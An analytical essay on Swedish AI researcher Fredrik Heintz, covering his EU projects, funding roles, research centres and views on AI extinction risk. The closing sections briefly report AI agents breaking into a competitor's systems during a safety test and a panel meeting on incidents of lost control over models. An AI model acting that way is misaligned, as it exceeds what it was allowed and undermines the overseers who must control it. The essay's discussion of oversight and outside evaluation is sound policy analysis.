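The success of large language models challenges TAILOR's thesis. In his April 2024 slides, Heintz answered "No!" to the question of whether one can trust ChatGPT. He listed its secret training data, confidently worded fabrications, false references and outdated knowledge, and wrote that it "cannot count or draw logical conclusions", but added that it was still useful.

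The point about logic is now out of date. By late 2026, large learned models could solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long programming tasks without their developers first writing down the rules of reasoning that the older symbolic approach would have required. If TAILOR's thesis had been that learning alone could never produce good reasoning, it would have been wrong.

But the thesis was about trust. A model may reason well in most cases and still invent a source in the next one, and its users need a way to tell the difference. The best example in Heintz's favour comes from mathematics. When a model writes a long proof in a formal language, people can rely on the result because a separate program checks every step against explicit logical rules. This combines a learned model that finds the proof with a reasoning program that checks it, although the combination is looser than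 in many of the hybrid systems in the roadmap.

Most tasks, however, have no such checker. No program can verify by logic alone that medical advice is sensible or that a summary is fair. In those areas developers have relied mainly on further training, testing and human review, which have made models more reliable without much symbolic reasoning. The phrase "the only way" therefore looks too strong. Heintz was more cautious in 2024, when he wrote that trustworthy AI "will most likely require" both approaches. That claim is still plausible, especially where a wrong answer has serious consequences and somebody can state the rules precisely.

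### Expertise in lawmaking and funding

When TAILOR presented the roadmap in 2022, Heintz also argued that AI law needed more input from researchers. He said that legal specialists wrote many of the proposals in the EU and its member states but lacked expert knowledge of AI. In his view, researchers could tell them what the field had achieved and so make "well-grounded decisions possible".

Heintz has a good point about feasibility. A law that requires a developer to explain every output, for instance, is of little use if no known method can do so reliably. Researchers have less authority over what the law should aim for, as his own example of justice shows. They can work out how much accuracy would be lost under each definition of fairness, but choosing between the definitions is a political decision.

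Heintz has had more direct influence on research funding through the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra), which five European organisations, including CLAIRE, founded in May 2021. In 2023 he sat on its board and led a working group on calls for proposals in the digital, industrial and space part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–2027, which has a budget of more than 95 billion euros. He is now one of Adra's vice presidents.

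He described the process to WASP. The working group gives the Commission ideas for future calls, and reference groups drawn from Adra's members comment in writing. National authorities separately advise their governments, which discuss the drafts with the Commission. Heintz said his group had obtained "an entirely new call based on what we believed was needed". He also said anyone who wants influence has to fit in with the EU's timetable and be ready to respond at short notice.

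This gives the Commission knowledge that its own officials may not have. It also favours institutions that can spare staff for such work, and Adra's members may later apply for the money they have helped to direct. That is hard to avoid in a specialised field, so it is important that the Commission keeps the final decision and that outsiders can see who proposed what.

### TrustLLM

Heintz's second large EU project, TrustLLM, focuses on language models. It received 7 million euros and was due to run from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2026, according to AI Sweden, the national AI centre that prepared the data and trained the main models. The project has 11 partners in Sweden, Germany, Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands. They started with the Germanic languages, including small ones such as Icelandic and Faroese, which commercial developers have less reason to serve.

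The partners wanted to improve three kinds of accuracy: on fixed facts, such as which company invented a technology; on facts that change, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year; and in combining facts from several sources. In NTNU's *TrustLLM*, Heintz said he would be happy if the project produced a reference model that attracted global attention.

By April 2025 the partners had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* states that the model outperformed "models like Llama-2 7B". This is a weak comparison, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before TrustLLM began. According to the same report, the project had no results beyond the state of the art apart from its research publications.

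The supporting work may stay useful for longer than the model. The partners built EuroEval, a platform that tests language models on seven tasks in eight languages. They also made adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model to a language such as Faroese without retraining the whole model. Trial applications included a Dutch chatbot for medical information and an Icelandic question-answering tool. CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* lists the adapters, training code and test data among the public deliverables, but not the 7.8-billion-parameter model, which the partners may have released elsewhere. None of the 18 publications it lists has Heintz as an author, which suggests he mainly led and organised the project.

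TrustLLM continued to support work on small languages. *Family Matters* (2025) adapted small language models to Faroese by transferring knowledge from related languages and merging models. *Beyond IceBERT* (October 2026) introduced Icelandic models with between 12 million and 1 billion parameters. These models are encoders, which represent text for tasks such as search and classification.

Other European projects have since trained larger general models. EuroLLM-22B has 22 billion parameters and covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. In December 2026, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announced a model trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, more than four times TrustLLM's total. Its developers also published most of the training data, the code and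 the logs.

English, mathematics and code make up 80% of Prelude's data, which leaves about 2 trillion tokens for all other languages, so these figures don't prove that TrustLLM's model is worse at, say, Icelandic. A fair comparison would run both models through the same EuroEval tests. But TrustLLM has not produced the reference model that Heintz hoped would attract global attention. Its clearer contribution is to data, testing and methods for languages with few speakers.

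Heintz seems to have accepted early that the project would involve compromises. At a seminar that Linköping University (2025) reported in August, he named privacy, copyright, factual accuracy, openness and geopolitics as the main ethical problems, and said that "perfect is the enemy of good". Respecting copyright, for example, means leaving out text that might have improved the model.

### The AI Act panel and the International AI Safety Report

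On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* confirms that Heintz is a member. He is one of three Swedes on the panel, the most that the selection rules allow from any country. Members serve in a personal capacity for a renewable 24-month term. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that they may not take instructions from anyone, must keep information confidential and must publish a declaration of interests.

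The panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for such models, on how to classify and test them. It can also alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. Under the Act, an alert can lead the Commission to request information from the developer or evaluate the model, but the panel cannot fine a company or withdraw a model. Heintz is now much closer to enforcement than he was in the High-Level Expert Group, whose guidelines were voluntary.

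On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The concern about losing control is close to the warning about autonomous agents in TAILOR's roadmap four years earlier.

Heintz is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. It is led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel. The contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes Heintz, Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Heintz's own CV is the source for his role in the 2025 edition. The role is to advise on the report, not to write it, and the 2026 list does not specify what each adviser contributed.

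## Swedish research programmes, government advice and statements on AI risk

### WASP and the Swedish AI Society

Heintz's European posts grew partly out of his position in Sweden. When he applied to the Commission's expert group in 2018, he chaired the Swedish AI Society, an association of AI researchers, and directed the graduate school of WASP. That year he also ran local arrangements for IJCAI-ECAI, a joint international and European AI conference in Stockholm. His CV lists the presidency of the society as a former post without dates, so 2018 is the only year in which he is known to have held it.

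WASP began in 2015 with money from the foundations of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish banking and industrial family. It aims to build up Swedish research in AI, autonomous systems and software, and to train researchers for universities and companies. In his WASP profile, Heintz calls it the largest research programme in Sweden. He helped write the application, and his colleagues asked him to direct the graduate school from the start. He describes accepting as "a career-changing decision".

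Students in the graduate school do their research at their own universities and meet for joint courses and study trips. Some are industrial doctoral students, who work for a company while earning their doctorate. Källström was one of them, and Heintz now supervises another from Saab.

The school had over 250 doctoral students in March 2020. Heintz's CV on Linköping University's staff page gives two undated figures, "450+" in one list and "more than 600" in another. The lower figure is probably older, though the higher one may also include graduates. By any of these counts, Heintz has affected the training of far more researchers through the school than through his own group, where he has supervised or co-supervised nine completed doctorates.

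He directed the school until 2025 and became co-director of WASP in January of that year. He also directed WASP-ED, the Wallenberg AI and Transformative Technologies Education Development Program, which deals with what universities teach rather than doctoral research. His CV lists a SEK 18.6 million grant for WASP-ED from 2022 to 2025.

WASP has also paid for much of Heintz's own research. Three of the five doctoral students who completed their degrees with him as main supervisor were WASP students, and the programme gave him SEK 4 million for the work on dividing agents among tasks. He told WASP that its large, long-term grants make it "a very good funding source". He has helped to run a programme that funds him, much as Adra's members may apply for funds they helped to shape. In a country of Sweden's size, it would be hard to find experienced leaders for such a programme who did not need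 its grants. The arrangement works only if other people decide on the leaders' own applications.

### The AI Commission

In December 2023 the Swedish government appointed the AI Commission, chaired by Carl-Henric Svanberg, the chairman of the truck maker AB Volvo. According to Linköping University (2023), its task was to propose how AI could advance Sweden as a research, industrial and welfare nation. Heintz had long argued that the country needed a comprehensive AI strategy. He hoped to contribute technical knowledge and experience of EU AI policy, and he wanted the commission to ensure that education at every level gave people the right skills. The members began work before the formal start in January 2024 because, he said, it was important to move quickly.

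Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology who writes about the risks of AI, criticised the appointment of another member, Mathias Sundin. In a blog post, Häggström (2024) attacked how Sundin had argued about extinction, cited him as an example of "accelerationists and AI risk deniers" and called his appointment "a small sign of governmental dysfunction". The criticism was not aimed at Heintz, but it raises a fair question about how seriously the commission would treat the worst risks.

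The commission published its roadmap, with 75 proposals, in November 2024, about eight months before its planned end. Heintz lists the roadmap among his contributions to science in his CV, although it is a policy document written by a committee. He does not specify there which proposals were his, so his share is hard to judge.

The researchers Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum objected that the roadmap does not address whether AI is needed at all. This objection applies even if the AI is safe. For example, a municipality with long queues for social services might buy a chatbot to answer applicants. The chatbot may be safe, accurate and lawful, and still be a worse use of the money than two more caseworkers or a shorter form. Planners who start from how to spread AI will tend to miss cheaper options, because nobody has the job of looking for them.

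In the commission's defence, the government had asked it how AI could help Sweden, not whether it could, and individual agencies can still turn down a system that doesn't suit them. But the first point mostly shifts the criticism to the government rather than answering it, and an agency that has been given money and targets for AI is not well placed to conclude that it needs none.

Heintz probably doesn't share the critics' starting point. Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum want the burden of proof to fall on those who would use AI. In his WASP profile, Heintz predicts that AI will probably help to solve each of society's major problems, which puts the burden on those who would do without it. His prediction leaves room for other measures, and he may well agree that particular projects are a waste of money.

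### RESIST and attacks on AI systems

Between December 2025 and December 2026, Heintz was chosen to lead three national centres with combined funding of SEK 545 million. The first was RESIST (Resilience and Security for Trustworthy AI Systems), which the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research selected from five applications. It has SEK 60 million over six years.

The funder wanted AI systems whose main parts keep working even after an attacker has got in, according to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research's *They get 60 million to protect AI systems against cyberattacks!* This is more demanding than keeping attackers out. For example, an attacker might quietly alter the readings from some of the meters that a power company's learned model uses to predict demand. A resilient system would detect that the altered readings don't fit the others, stop relying on them and use a simpler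 forecast until somebody had found the fault.

The RESIST centre combines security and AI research. Linköping University's *RESIST* explains that security researchers have realistic ideas of what attackers do and AI researchers have methods for making models robust, but the two groups rarely work together. The centre has four themes: checking that models are trustworthy throughout their life cycle, protecting them from attack while they run, making sure software written with AI's help is secure, and designing systems of AI agents that can withstand failures. The researchers plan to test their results on critical infrastructure, software services, and robots and vehicles, and they will also advise policymakers.

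When Linköping University (2025) announced the centre, Heintz said that society was becoming dependent on AI while security threats were growing. He also thought many risks were hard to anticipate, since people realise what they need only when they are exposed to those risks. Because this makes it difficult to plan six years of research, the centre treats the four themes as a starting point, to be changed as the field develops, and works with partners who have already met some of the threats.

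Those partners include Ericsson, the mining equipment maker Epiroc, Siemens Energy, Sectra, the defence company Saab, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency. Lund University, Örebro University and the research institute RISE conduct the research with Linköping. The four share the grant, which is about SEK 10 million a year. KTH's *Call for Proposals* (2025) gives the terms as "40+20 million", with full funding only after a successful midterm evaluation.

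### CHASS and drone swarms

The same foundation gave another SEK 60 million over six years to the Center for Heterogeneous Adaptive Swarm Systems (CHASS), which it picked from nine applications. The researchers want swarms of different machines, such as flying drones, ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft, to work as a single unit with little human control. A central part of the plan is SwarmOS, an operating system that would let engineers add a new type of drone without rewriting the rest of the software.

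Heintz addressed the aim of minimal human control when Linköping University (2026) announced the centre in April. He said that a swarm may have to work where communication is impossible, so a person can't follow every step. Even then, he said, "it is still humans who assign the mission and define the boundaries".

This is a weaker form of control than approving each action, and how much weaker depends on the boundaries. "Stay above 50 metres and return by noon" is easy to state and for a drone to check, and the timed rules in Heintz's doctoral thesis could express it. "Don't fly close to people" is just as easy to state, but the drone can obey it only if it recognises people through smoke, snow or a dirty lens. CHASS has research themes on perception and on how people and swarms interact, and its plans include legal and ethical questions.

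The centre has links to defence. In *They receive 60 million for the center for drone swarms*, the foundation calls the three large industrial partners "dual-use relevant", meaning their technology has both civilian and military uses. These partners are Saab, Sectra Communications and the military vehicle maker BAE Systems Hägglunds. The Swedish Defence Research Agency also takes part, and Linköping Science Park contributes a network called Defence Hub Sweden. The civilian partners include the smaller company Deep Forestry and the Swedish Civil Aviation Administration.

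The university and the foundation name rescue work, environmental monitoring and the protection of critical infrastructure as uses. Linköping University's *Research at CHASS* lists five test scenarios of increasing difficulty, from mapping a large area and searching for missing people to "Protection Against Drone Swarms". None of the five is an attack, but a swarm that can divide up a forest, keep going without radio contact and replace lost members has abilities that an armed force would also want for other missions, which is presumably why the partners are interested.

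That complicates the centre's promise to release its core technologies as open-source software. Open code lets fire services and small companies use the results without depending on Saab, and lets outsiders look for faults. It also lets anyone else use the results, including the people whose drones Sweden wants protection against. The researchers could keep some parts closed, since the promise covers only "core technologies", but they would have to separate the code for coordinating a rescue from the code for coordinating an attack, and the two are often the same.

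CHASS must also train at least 14 doctoral students. Heintz's WASP grant for research on dividing agents among tasks was SEK 4 million and seems to have paid mainly for Präntare's doctorate. At SEK 4 million each, 14 students would cost SEK 56 million, nearly all of CHASS's grant. The engineers, aircraft and test flights will therefore probably depend heavily on the partners and on other projects. Heintz and his colleagues officially launched the centre on 25 November 2026.

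### The Robotics Institute of Sweden

A week later, on 2 December, the Swedish Research Council and Vinnova chose Linköping to host the Robotics Institute of Sweden, with Heintz as its leader. It is by far the largest of his centres, with SEK 425 million over five years and a possible five-year extension. Its funding is roughly three times TAILOR's budget, which covered 54 partners.

The Swedish Research Council's *65 applications to establish clusters of excellence for groundbreaking technology* (2026) reported 65 applications in June, and five succeeded. Linköping describes the SEK 425 million as coming from both funders, but the final sum may be higher. According to Evertiq's *Fotonik, robotik och AI bland klustren i ny miljardsatsning* (2026), the Research Council alone gives each cluster between SEK 394 and 425 million, and Vinnova may add to that, up to about SEK 700 million in all.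 The SEK 425 million is probably the Research Council's share, since it is exactly the top of that range. The funding runs from 2027 to 2031.

Heintz justified the institute by telling Linköping University that robots can now learn new tasks but are "not yet reliable because they don't know when they're wrong". A learned system generally produces some action whatever its sensors detect. For example, a forestry machine trained on summer images will still choose where to grip logs that are under snow, and its choice may not show that it is a guess. Heintz added that the problem is worst where data are scarce, which makes sense because there are then few past failures to learn from.

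Detecting a decent robot's errors is hard because most of its actions are correct. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 grips a day and five are bad. A detector catches four of the five, but also flags 2% of the good grips. That gives four true alarms and about 20 false ones a day, so an operator who checks them will find nothing wrong five times out of six and may soon stop checking. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more bad grips.

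Heintz also wants the robot to recover after it detects a problem. The safe response depends on the situation. Stopping is reasonable for a cart in an empty mine tunnel, but not for a machine holding a log above someone's head. The combination of learning and explicit reasoning that Heintz has argued for since TAILOR could help here, with a learned detector identifying that something is wrong and rules about the site determining what the machine may do next.

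Researchers from eight universities will take part: Linköping, Lund, Uppsala, Örebro, Luleå, Umeå, Chalmers and KTH. Partners outside the universities will provide mines, forests, building sites and factories for tests. Linköping's announcement names no defence partner. Evertiq lists the Swedish Defence Research Agency, ABB Robotics and Ericsson among the organisations behind the five clusters, but doesn't connect the agency to this one.

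The institute will also study how robots change work, who is responsible when a robot causes harm, and how to apply the AI Act. Heintz calls this research essential for trust. It was also a condition of the funding, since the government's order to the Research Council, *Uppdrag till Vetenskapsrådet att inrätta ett program för excellenskluster för banbrytande teknik*, requires every cluster to include social science and the humanities. Some of the work could take up the question that Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum found missing from the roadmap. Heintz seems to have already answered it for robotics. He considers robots necessary in forestry, mining, factories and healthcare because of the shortage of workers, and says the EU and Sweden "can't afford to delay" while the United States and China invest so heavily.

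### Extinction risk and outside evaluation

Three months before that announcement, the public debate was about slowing AI down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic, warning that AI could end humanity. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about it. AI agents had also broken into a competitor's systems during a safety test, and OpenAI and Anthropic said development had to slow.

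Heintz took a calmer view in an interview with *Aktuellt*, a news programme on the public broadcaster SVT. Söderlund (2026) reported in *Svensk professor om AI-risken* on 16 September that Heintz considered the risk "low" but thought it could not be excluded. He was not afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, but he saw reason to worry about how unpredictable some models are. He also said that people outside the companies have very little insight into the systems, and that there are too few independent observers to evaluate them. He thought more outside evaluation would improve both transparency and understanding.

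Häggström wants much stronger action. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he calls AI development "the single greatest risk factor for the remainder of the 2020s", ahead of climate change and rising geopolitical tension. The title of the Swedish original means "AI development must be curbed as soon as possible". The usual argument for such urgency is that AI able to do AI research could speed up its own improvement, leaving people little time to correct mistakes.

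In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had a personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade of above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk, so he and Heintz may not disagree if Heintz was thinking mainly of today's systems. They probably do disagree about the next ten years, because few people would call a one-in-ten chance of extinction "low".

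Heintz's disagreement with Häggström is less about the probability than it first appears, because someone could accept Heintz's estimate and still want to curb development. A 1% risk is low by everyday standards, but 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, and governments spend a great deal to prevent much smaller expected losses. To oppose a slowdown, one would have to think that the risk is far below 1%, that a slowdown would not reduce it much, or that the lost benefits would be too great. Heintz's remarks about Sweden's need for robots suggest that he gives the benefits a lot of weight, although a forestry robot that can detect its own errors is very different from the superintelligence that Häggström wants to stop.

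Outside evaluation is easier for all sides to support because it doesn't require agreement on the size of the risk. It also answers Forlini's question with something governments can demand, and Heintz can press for it as a member of the AI Act's scientific panel. But evaluators can only report what they find, and somebody else must have the power to halt a dangerous model. Heintz's own estimate is also hard to support if outsiders have as little insight into these systems as he says, because neither he nor anyone else outside the companies would have very good grounds for confidence that the risk is low.
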